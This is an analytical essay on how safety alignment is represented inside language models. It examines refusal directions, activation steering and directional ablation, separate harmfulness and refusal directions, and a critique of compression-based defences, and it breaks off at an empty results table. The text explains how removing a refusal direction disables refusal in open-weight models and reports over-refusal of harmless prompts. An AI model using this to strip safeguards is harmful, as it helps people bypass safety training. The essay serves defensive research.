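# Safety Alignment Without a Linear Safety Direction, and What It Means for Activation-Level Defences

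## How a model can hold a concept as a direction in its activations

Safety alignment trains a large language model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Developers usually check the result by sending prompts and reading the replies. Researchers can also inspect the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing a reply. A model has behavioural alignment if it refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones when nobody alters its activations or weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in the activations controlled refusal in 13 open chat models, so anyone able to change the activations could largely switch refusal off.

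A year later, in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argued that developers can avoid this weakness. They reported that attacks along a single direction mostly failed on models they had fine-tuned with compressed activations. The claim matters for activation-level defences, which read a model's activations, change them, or train the model to withstand changes to them. Many of these defences look for such a direction or push along it.

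### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examines eleven open models. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

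A layer keeps the list it receives and adds two corrections to it. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one token at a time) then processes the result. For an activation x the step is:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads and adds to, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final token's activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

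Safety training changes the probabilities that a model assigns to replies. Teo and colleagues write out the standard form of fine-tuning, in which developers collect harmful prompts x with refusals y and adjust the weights to lower −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to reply y given prompt x. They add a second term of the same form for benign prompts with suitable answers, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything. Other developers use preference optimisation, which raises the probability of better replies relative to worse ones. Neither objective includes the model's activations. Two models with quite different internals can give the same replies and have the same loss, so safety training does not determine how a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

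### The linear representation hypothesis

One proposal about that form has dominated the research. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as linear directions, where a linear direction is a single vector in activation space along which a concept increases or decreases. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact formal version. Each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ, and the activation h is their sum:

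h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this view with a text about the Matterhorn, which produces an activation that extends far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak" at once. To measure how strongly an activation expresses one of these concepts, a researcher multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the concept's direction and adds up the products.

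The idea is older than today's large language models. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on early analogy tests but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

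Their survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. The strong version is false, because several language models place the days of the week around a circle, and no single vector exists along which "day of the week" increases. This representation is non-linear, meaning that the information is present and the model uses it, but no flat boundary or single direction captures it. The weak version can't be refuted, because whenever a concept turns out not to be linear, a supporter can answer that it was never one of the features the hypothesis covered.

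Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset before claiming that anything is linear. Work on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on game records and tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate. When a later team asked instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine those two facts in the required way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. The claim that "safety is linear"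 is therefore incomplete without a specified model, layer, set of prompts and definition of "safety".

Some proofs derive linear structure from the way models turn activations into next-token probabilities, but Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs cover only the last layer. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

### Measuring with a direction

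The usual way to look for a direction is to compare averages. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtracts:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means vector. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and r̂ is the same vector scaled to length one. Two operations then test what the direction does in the model under study:

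- **addition:** x becomes x + r
- **removal:** x becomes x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number, the amount of x along r̂. Removing the direction sets that amount to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Linear steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations or removing one direction from them. A direction is a refusal direction if removing it lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal.

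Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r to a harmless activation at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), whose first entry matches the harmful average. Removing the component along r̂ from a harmful activation at (5, 2) gives (0, 2).

Arditi and colleagues used these operations on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and tested the effect of removal on 100 other harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They estimated the refusal score, the share of prompts a model refuses, by searching each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share of replies that a separate classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judged safe. Unaltered,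 the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts. Removing the direction lowered both scores in every model. Adding it had the reverse effect on 100 harmless prompts. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga can be dangerous.

That is a strong result for such a crude method, and much later work builds on it. The researchers described it as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction, and warned that it might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

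Later work has qualified this finding. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, objected to setting the component along r̂ to zero. In the two-entry example, harmless prompts average 1 along r̂, but removal sets every activation's component to 0, a value that ordinary prompts may never produce. In a recurrent model they tested, removal produced gibberish, while a corrected operation that used the average for non-refused prompts as its neutral point produced coherent text. Gibberish also distorts scoring, because it contains no apology and a phrase search therefore counts it as a failure to refuse, even though it helps nobody do harm. Other researchers questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that found cones of directions able to control refusal, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There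 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### Four claims behind the word "linear"

Papers on this subject use "linear" for at least four claims, and evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a probe can read the concept. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a weighted sum of activation values. Its boundary between classes is flat, and two classes that such a boundary can divide are called linearly separable. Saglam and colleagues test for this by fitting a linear classifier that allows almost no errors. The test needs a lot of data, so they dropped two subject areas with fewer than 4,000 texts each, because a set with fewer points than the space has dimensions is trivially separable. For example, a flat boundary can almost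 always divide 256 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels are assigned at random, so only accuracy on prompts the probe has never seen counts as evidence. Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a model forms a representation as logically distinct from the claim that it uses one, and testing the second requires an intervention.

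Researchers also infer linearity from plots. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and researchers plot activations with thousands of dimensions along only the top two. If a straight line separates the classes in the plot, a flat boundary separates the same points in the full space. But classes that overlap in the plot may still be separable by a flat boundary in the full space. Prompts differ in topic, length and style, and these differences may fill the top two components while the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies along the thirtieth. Teo and colleagues treat distinct clusters in these plots as a sign of linear structure and overlapping clusters as a sign that it is missing, and they support this reading with probes. Saglam and colleagues left such plots out of their study because they often distort high-dimensional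 geometry.

A stronger, causal claim is that moving activations along one direction changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this directly by adding a vector in that direction to the activations. If the behaviour changes, the later layers respond to that vector, but other vectors might work equally well.

The strongest claim is that one direction accounts for all of the behaviour. The natural test is to remove that direction, since any refusal that remains must depend on something else. But even if refusal disappeared completely, several directions could still matter, because disrupting one might be enough to break the mechanism. The 2024 experiments come closest to supporting the claim for plainly harmful prompts in the 13 models, but the later findings of several directions are evidence against it as a general account.

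If steering fails, meaning that adding and removing r barely changes what a model does, that is evidence only about r at the layer tested. A probe may still detect harm from the activations with high accuracy, and a different vector, or r at another layer, may still change the behaviour. Showing that the model has no linear safety direction at all would require ruling out these possibilities separately.

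### Recognising harm and refusing

The phrase "safety direction" is also ambiguous, because a model may represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its refusal. The usual comparison sets make the two hard to distinguish. A well-aligned model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so r mixes the contrast between harmful and harmless with the contrast between refused and answered. Separating them requires cases where the model makes a mistake, either by answering a harmful prompt or by refusing a harmless one.

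Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful prompts that three open models had answered and harmless prompts that they had refused (over-refusal). They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, wrongly refused prompts mostly grouped with harmless ones, and wrongly answered prompts with harmful ones. At the end of the input, the grouping reversed and matched whether the model was about to refuse or answer. So in many cases of over-refusal, the model's activations correctly represent the request as harmless, but the model still refuses.

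The researchers then took a difference-in-means vector at each position. On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is weak evidence at most that the directions represent different concepts, because Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces of this size. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers appended a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". This made "No", the word associated with refusal, the correct answer for a harmless request. On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the two vectors had represented the same concept, they would have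 affected the answer in the same way.

Work from 2026 also finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separate, and it locates much of the refusal late in the network. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and that its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of models before and after post-training and finds that MLP contributions to refusal become more concentrated in late layers. However, the separation may not be equally sharp everywhere. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and grow less similar through layers 20 to 28, so someone who studied only layer 12 could easily mistake them for one direction.

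A monitor that reads activations would do better to look for harm than for refusal, because harm often remains detectable when refusal has failed. A defence that steers a model towards refusal can make it refuse more harmless requests without changing how it represents them.

### Who can alter activations

Adding or removing a vector requires access to the model's computation. People who use a closed model through a website or programming interface can only exchange text with it and can't access the residual stream, whereas anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine and change any activation. The experiments therefore use open-weight models, which still trail the strongest closed ones, and Teo and colleagues restrict their concern to models whose internals outsiders can manipulate.

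The same fact limits defences. The developer of a closed model can run a monitor or a steering step alongside it, and users cannot switch these off. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads them decides whether to run either one. Only defences trained into the weights come with the download, and further fine-tuning can undo even those.

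## The argument that a safe model can lack a linear safety direction

Since safety training does not determine how a model represents harm, a model could refuse well while its harmful and harmless prompts lie in a pattern that no flat boundary divides. Teo and colleagues argue that such a pattern protects a model from linear steering. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones.
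2. No flat boundary divides its activations on harmful prompts from its activations on harmless ones.
3. Linear steering needs a direction that leads from one group to the other.
4. Linear steering therefore finds nothing to use, and the model goes on refusing.

They state the claim most directly in an appendix, which describes their fine-tuned models as "strongly safety aligned, but not representing the concept of safety linearly". The main text refers more cautiously to a "potential non-linear encoding".

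The appendix also addresses the possibility that a search for a refusal direction could fail simply because the model has lost its safety training and has no refusals to remove. Teo and colleagues therefore tested their models without altering the activations, and the compressed models still refused 85 to 100% of the harmful prompts. They also tested harmless prompts, which matters because a model that refuses everything would keep refusing under attack too.

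*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, points out that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than the activations it comes from. A model that refuses the right prompts must therefore have information in its activations about whether a prompt is harmful, and the dispute is about the form that information takes.

Why would it take a non-linear form? Teo and colleagues compress some of the model's computations into fewer dimensions, and they support this with a result from learning theory. Suppose we give N activations random labels of +1 and −1 and ask how closely the best linear function can match them. The average over many random labellings is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. For linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most L, and normally distributed activations with D dimensions,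 they show that it is at most about

L√(D/N)

Linear functions are less flexible with fewer dimensions. From this, Teo and colleagues infer that a concept that used to lie along one direction will spread over several, and that an attacker will find it harder to obtain an effective steering vector.

That inference is much weaker than the bound, because the bound concerns random labels and harmfulness isn't a random label. A concept can lie along a single direction even in a two-dimensional space. Halving D also lowers the bound by only about 29%. And a less flexible family is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample, so a direction an attacker estimates from N prompts should work better on new prompts. The theory gives a reason to try compression, but only experiments can show that the representation is non-linear.

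### A two-dimensional example

A toy model shows how the argument could work and where it can fail. Suppose activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂. Harmful prompts produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless prompts produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the later layers trigger a refusal whenever x₁x₂ > 0, the model refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones. This pattern is called exclusive-or (XOR), and it is a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve.

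The harmful and harmless activations both average (0, 0), so the difference-in-means vector is zero. Adding it does nothing, and it has no direction to remove.

No straight line sorts all four points correctly. If a line had both harmful points on one side and both harmless points on the other, (0, 0) would have to lie on both sides, because it is halfway between the two harmful points and also halfway between the two harmless ones. A line can sort at most three of the four points correctly, for example by classing a point as harmful when x₁ + x₂ > 1.

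A probe trained in the usual way would do even worse. A linear function's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation, so if two classes have the same average activation, every linear function gives them the same average score. *LEACE* proves that two classes have the same average activation if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex, so training in the toy model would end with a probe that gives every prompt a 50% chance of being harmful, even though a line with 75% accuracy exists.

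Up to here the example supports Teo and colleagues. But a researcher who ignored the averages and tried other directions would get these results:

| Prompt | Unaltered | After removing (1, 1)/√2 | After removing (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1), refuses | (0, 0), answers | (1, 1), refuses |
| Harmful | (−1, −1), refuses | (0, 0), answers | (−1, −1), refuses |
| Harmless | (1, −1), answers | (1, −1), answers | (0, 0), answers |
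| Harmless | (−1, 1), answers | (−1, 1), answers | (0, 0), answers |

Removing (1, 1)/√2 ends all refusal, while removing (1, −1)/√2 changes nothing. Adding (2, 2) to every activation makes the model refuse all four prompts, and adding (2, −2) makes it answer all four. So this model has no linear boundary and a difference-in-means vector of zero, yet linear steering fully controls whether it refuses.

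The result holds whether or not the later layers refuse at (0, 0), because in both cases one of the two removals changes the model's behaviour. If they did refuse there, removing (1, 1)/√2 would change nothing, but removing (1, −1)/√2 would make the model refuse every prompt.

This model's two dimensions make steering look easier than it is. Removing any direction from a plane leaves only a line, so nearly every removal disturbs the model. If the same pattern occupied two dimensions out of 4,096, removing a random direction would barely affect it, and an attacker would need to find the right plane.

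Real models may also store more than x₁ and x₂. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks (2024), who observed that directions for the XOR of two features are common in models. If the toy activations had a third entry equal to x₁x₂, it would be 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and a flat boundary would separate them perfectly. A plot of only the first two entries would still show the XOR pattern. The toy example proves that a safe model need not have a linear safety direction, but it is not evidence that any language model stores harmfulness this way.

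### Failing to find a direction

Teo and colleagues searched for steering vectors with the method of Arditi and colleagues, which computes a difference-in-means vector at every layer and token position, then keeps the one that most changes refusal on a separate set of prompts. A model with 32 layers and, say, five token positions would give 160 candidates, all of them difference-in-means vectors. In the toy model, the search would fail because the difference in means is zero, and it would never test (1, 1)/√2.

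An average over a finite sample of prompts always has some error, so the search would return a short vector made of sampling noise. The removal step first scales this vector to length one, which hides how short it was. A researcher could then remove this arbitrary direction from every layer, see no effect, and conclude that refusal has no linear direction.

A failed search is evidence that no direction works, but only to the extent that the search could have found other directions. There is reason to expect that others exist. The work on cones of directions that *Minionese* summarises used gradient-based optimisation to find cones that each contain infinitely many directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports that vectors for various other behaviours shift a model's safety.

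Experiments that start from a probe can also miss a direction when the model's activations contain two copies of the same information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a case in which the later layers use one copy and the probe reads the other. If a researcher edits the activations to change the probe's output, the edit changes only the unused copy. The behaviour stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use the information.

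A probe can also find information that a network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One part of its activations equals i + j, so a probe can read that sum perfectly. But the output weights on that part are zero, so changing it would not affect the network's output.

Linear separability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for linear steering. Steering requires a vector that the later layers respond to, and that vector need not point from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

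Two classes can also fail to be linearly separable even though their averages are far apart. Suppose 99 harmful prompts lie at (5, 1) and one lies at (1, 1), together with all the harmless prompts. No flat boundary divides the classes perfectly, yet the difference-in-means vector is (3.96, 0), almost as long as it would be without the exception. Steering would lack a usable difference-in-means vector only if the averages coincided or nearly coincided, which is a far stronger condition than some overlap between the classes.

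### What the output layer requires

At the last layer the room for non-linear patterns shrinks, because the model's own next step is linear. The model has a fixed vector u for each token in its vocabulary and scores a token by multiplying u with the final activation h. Token a therefore beats token b exactly when

(u_a − u_b)ᵀh > 0

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) note in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that this inequality describes one side of a flat boundary. Converting scores into probabilities preserves their order. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models also rescale the activation just before this step, but dividing by a positive number cannot move a point across the boundary.

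Token *a* is the model's most probable next token only where it has a higher probability than every other token, so the region where it does is the overlap of many half-spaces. Such a region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) prove this for the last layer of networks that choose among classes in the same way, in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*.

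Suppose the four toy activations were final activations, every refusal began with "I", and every answer began with "Here". "I" would be the most likely token at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it would also have to be the most likely token at their midpoint, (0, 0). But (0, 0) is also the midpoint of the two points where "Here" is most likely, so "Here" would have to be the most likely token there too. Both can't be true, so the XOR pattern is impossible in this case. More generally, if all refusals begin with one token and all answers with another, a flat boundary separates refused prompts from answered ones at the last layer.

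The formula also implies that, for any model, adding a large enough multiple of u_b − u_a to a final activation makes token b score higher than token a. So no training method can remove every last-layer direction that affects the choice between two first tokens, although a model may still refuse in the words that follow. Any claim that a model is immune to linear steering must therefore be about earlier layers or whole replies.

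How strict the limit is depends on how replies begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) lists "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" as typical openings of a refusal. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and evaluating dialogue systems, uses "I" as a proxy for refusal. The openings of answers vary more. In the *SDialog* test, the most likely first token on harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

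This variety allows non-linear patterns. If only "I" opens a refusal but several tokens open answers, the refused activations must lie in one convex region, while the answered ones can lie all around it. If the toy activations have a third entry that equals 1 for every prompt, "I" can be the most likely first token in a diagonal band that contains both harmful points, while "Here" is most likely on one side of the band and "Sure" on the other. No flat boundary then divides refusals from answers. The limit still rules out an answered prompt whose final activation lies between those of two refused prompts.

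The refusing region need not be convex when several tokens can begin a refusal. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters in the XOR pattern and a classifier that has a separate label for each cluster. In the toy model, "I" could score highest at (1, 1), "Sorry" at (−1, −1), "Here" at (1, −1) and "Sure" at (−1, 1) if their scores were x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ respectively. Each token's region is convex, but the union of the regions for the two refusing tokens, "I" and "Sorry", is not.

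Ravfogel and colleagues also tested this on real activations, which they got by running the language model BERT on short biographies. They removed gender information from the activations until linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. Classifiers with four to eight labels still recovered almost all the information about gender. The experiment shows that the information survived in a usable form. It leaves open whether ordinary models use such patterns, because the researchers trained these classifiers specifically to reveal gender.

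Refusals vary in form. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one set of features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B cut formal refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the replies became deflections, which change the subject without an explicit "I cannot".

The limit also applies to only one token at a time. If a refusal begins "I cannot help" and an answer begins "I would suggest", both activations at the end of the prompt lie in the region where "I" is the most likely next token, and they can form any pattern within it. The model can compute the difference one token later by attending to the prompt again, and a flat boundary has to separate "cannot" from "would" only at that point. The refusal score can't be used to tell whether refusals and answers differ at the first token or later, because it counts phrases such as "I cannot" anywhere in the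 reply.

This matters for the evidence from Teo and colleagues, who took the activations for their probes and plots from the last layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses the first token of its reply. If a model begins nearly all its refusals with "I" but hardly any of its answers, its activations for harmful and harmless prompts cannot be thoroughly mixed there. Overlap at that point is therefore a reason to check which tokens actually begin the replies.

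### From one layer to the whole model

The limit does not apply to earlier layers, because non-linear computation follows them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the geometry of neural networks, notes that two layers are enough to give a class several disconnected regions. In the toy model, a single MLP can compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂) and write their sum into an empty third entry of the residual stream. The sum is 2 for both harmful prompts and 0 for both harmless ones. One layer later, the difference-in-means vector is therefore (0, 0, 2), and a flat boundary classifies every prompt correctly.

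The same model can therefore have a useless difference-in-means vector at one layer and an excellent one at the next. This matters in practice because a model that acts on a non-linear pattern must eventually turn it into token scores, and computing something like the third entry is a natural way to do so.

Measurements on language models also change greatly with depth, so a result from one layer can describe another badly. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports that differently worded versions of prompts were separable as early as layer 1, but a difference-in-means direction first predicted refusal with an AUC above 0.95 at layer 31. (The AUC is the chance that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one.) In Gemma 2 9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* finds features that recognise content at layer 9 and features for apologies and safety warnings at layer 31.

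Some evidence suggests that regions in earlier layers are simpler than they need to be. Tětková and colleagues took pairs of activations that a network assigned to the same class, computed ten evenly spaced points between them, and ran each point through the remaining layers. In models of images, audio, text and other data, the intermediate points often stayed in the class, and fine-tuning generally made the regions more convex. But the classes were things like image categories, and a convex region can still have other classes on every side, as the band in the toy model does. The finding makes scattered refusal regions less likely but doesn't rule out a non-linear boundary.

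The argument of Teo and colleagues therefore needs evidence for two inferences. Researchers have to try vectors that do not come from averages before inferring "no causal direction" from "not separable". Generalising from one layer to all layers also requires measuring separability throughout the network and at several token positions, including the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction. The existing steering search covered every layer and position but tried only difference-in-means vectors. The probes and plots could have revealed other linear boundaries, but they covered only the last layer and the last token. Both sets of tests could therefore have missed a direction in the middle layers that differs from the difference in means.

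## Models fine-tuned through compressed activations

In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), Teo and colleagues tested their argument on three open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Qwen2 7B. They added a compression step to each model, fine-tuned it to refuse harmful prompts, and then tried to steer it. The best result was on Llama 2, where vector addition cut the original model's refusals of harmful prompts from 97% to 3%, but one compressed version still refused 95%. This large effect could have causes other than a non-linear representation of safety.

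### Wider models and clearer concepts

The compression is based on the hypothesis that only wide models, whose activations have many dimensions, represent abstract concepts along linear directions. Testing this requires narrow models, some of which had no safety-trained version, so Teo and colleagues studied emotion, which they considered about as abstract as safety. One positive prompt describes a message from a crush who wants to spend time together, and one negative prompt describes someone who promises to meet but never turns up.

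They plotted activations from Qwen 0.5B (896 dimensions), GPT-2 XL (1,600), Qwen 7B (3,584) and Llama 2 7B (4,096) along the top two principal components. At layer 3, positive and negative prompts overlapped in all four models. At the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the two wider models but still overlapped in the two narrower ones. Linear probes were also clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions when tested on emotions absent from the probes' training data.

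The wide models also have several times as many parameters, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. A model that is better at interpreting emotional situations may represent them more clearly at any width. The layer 3 result also suggests that width alone is not enough, because Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions there too. A cleaner test would project Llama 2's last-layer activations down to 896 dimensions and train the same probe on them.

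The paper concludes from this evidence that models become both more capable and easier to steer as they get larger, which it calls the "Paradox of Linear Separability". Its own results fit this poorly, since vector addition cut refusal to 1% in a Qwen model with only 896 dimensions.

### The bound for 256 prompts

The theoretical case for compression is the bound L√(D/N) on how well linear functions can match random labels. Arditi and colleagues computed their vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, so N = 256 is a realistic value. Halving the width of Llama 2 then gives:

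- D = 4,096: L√(4096/256) = 4L
- D = 2,048: L√(2048/256) ≈ 2.83L

To interpret these values, suppose activations follow a standard normal distribution in every dimension and we label 256 prompts +1 or −1 at random. A linear rule gives a prompt with activations x the score wᵀx, where w has length L. If we pick w before seeing the labels, the scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of L. The best-fitting w places the average prompt about 4L on the correct side of zero at the full width, and about 2.83L at half the width. At both widths, it fits nearly every random label.

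Teo and colleagues also mention the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of linear rules, which is the largest number of points that such rules can label in every possible way. It equals D + 1, so it falls from 4,097 to 2,049. Both are far above 256, so the conclusion is the same.

The bound also contains no term for the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose their averages lie 10 units apart and each class scatters by 1 unit in every direction. A flat boundary halfway between the averages then misclassifies fewer than one prompt in a million, whether the space has 4,096 dimensions, 2,048 or two.

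The effect of compression on this gap depends on the projection. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which underlies one of the paper's two methods, guarantees that n points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε² while keeping the squared distance between any two of them within a factor of 1 ± ε. An ordinary random projection from 4,096 to 2,048 dimensions typically changes a squared distance by about 3%, so the averages in the example would stay about 10 units apart. The scatter would grow to about 1.4 units in each direction, because the same total variation would be spread over half as many dimensions. The boundary would then misclassify about one prompt in 5,000, a loss of accuracy too small to detect by testing a probe on a few hundred prompts.

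A more severe compression, such as a random projection to 64 dimensions, would raise the scatter to about 8 units, and the same boundary would misclassify about 27% of prompts. These figures are only a guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a trained projection can keep the directions that matter. Still, halving the width should leave a wide margin mostly intact, so the theory gives little reason to expect a non-linear representation unless the compression is drastic.

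### Projecting the queries and keys of one head

The first of the two methods changes the attention component, which has 32 heads working in parallel in each layer of Llama 2 7B. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of 128 numbers. It multiplies the current token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the products into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Queries and keys thus determine which tokens the head reads from, and values determine what it passes on.

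Teo and colleagues shorten the queries and keys with a fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform (FJLT), a quick way to compute a random projection. The transform flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, mixes all the entries through a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, and randomly combines the results into a shorter list. In Llama 2, they apply it to one head in every layer and reduce that head's queries and keys from 128 numbers to 64. They keep 96 numbers in Gemma and 64 in Qwen, where they change only the last eight layers.

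Because the same projection applies to queries and keys, their products should stay roughly the same, and the head should attend to roughly the same tokens. The paper gives this as the reason to expect the model to keep working. But a projection that preserves distances well enough to keep attention intact should also preserve a wide gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which weakens the case for expecting protection.

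The larger problem is that this method doesn't compress the activations that an attacker steers. It leaves the values, the other 31 heads, the MLPs and the residual stream at full size. A layer of Llama 2 has 4,096 query dimensions across all its heads, and the projection removes 64 of them, or 1.6%. Steering vectors act on the residual stream, where D is still 4,096 and the bound remains 4L, so the bound cannot explain any protection the method provides.

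After adding the projection, the researchers fine-tuned each model only on harmful prompts, using 256 of them paired with refusals that Llama 2 had written. The prompts came from an earlier red-teaming dataset and did not overlap with the test sets. The training objective raises the probability of each token in the refusal, but its effect weakens once the model gives that token a higher probability than the original model did. A parameter called β controls how quickly the effect weakens. This limit is strictest for the second to fifth tokens of the reply and very loose after that, as in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

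### A bottleneck after the first layer

The other method does compress the residual stream, but only at one point. Teo and colleagues insert a small module between the first and second layers:

x_compressed = σ(x W_down W_up)

The matrix W_down turns the 4,096 numbers of a Llama 2 activation into K numbers, and W_up turns them back into 4,096. The function σ then processes each of these, and the second layer receives only the result. All the information about the prompt that reaches that layer must therefore pass through K numbers per token.

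The paper calls this module a linear autoencoder but also describes σ as a nonlinearity, without naming the function. The compressed activations would lie in a flat K-dimensional subspace if σ left its input unchanged, but they need not if σ is nonlinear.

Either way, the restriction does not last. The second layer and the thirty after it each add attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, and these outputs can point in any of the 4,096 dimensions. An attacker who picks a vector at layer 15 is therefore working in the full space. The bottleneck also comes before most of the relevant processing, because a single layer can do little to combine words into a judgement about harm. So this module limits the information that later layers receive, but it doesn't stop them from building a linear safety direction out of that information.

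The training data combined refusals of harmful prompts with answers to harmless prompts from the Alpaca instruction set. Each original model wrote its own answers to the harmless prompts, so the method needs a new dataset for every model family. Gemma tended to learn to answer everything, so the researchers increased its harmful examples from 256 to 586.

The paper gives two different sets of values for K. In its main results, K is 2,048 for Llama 2, 1,536 for Gemma and 1,792 for Qwen. The appendix on training settings lists 64, 96 and 64, which are the values for the FJLT models. These smaller values are probably a copying error, because another part of the appendix, which compares bottlenecks at different layers, again gives 2,048 and describes it as half of Llama 2's width. The difference matters for the theory because K = 64 would lower the bound at the compressed point from 2.83L to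 0.5L. Anyone repeating the experiment should take K from the paper's source code or run both versions.

### Refusal under steering

The main tests used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Scores for fine-tuned models are averages over five runs. As a control, Teo and colleagues also fine-tuned each model without compression, separately with each method's training settings. This was needed because extra training on refusals could by itself make a model harder to steer.

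| Model | Version | Harmful refused, unaltered | Harmful refused, steered | Harmless refused, unaltered | Harmless refused, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
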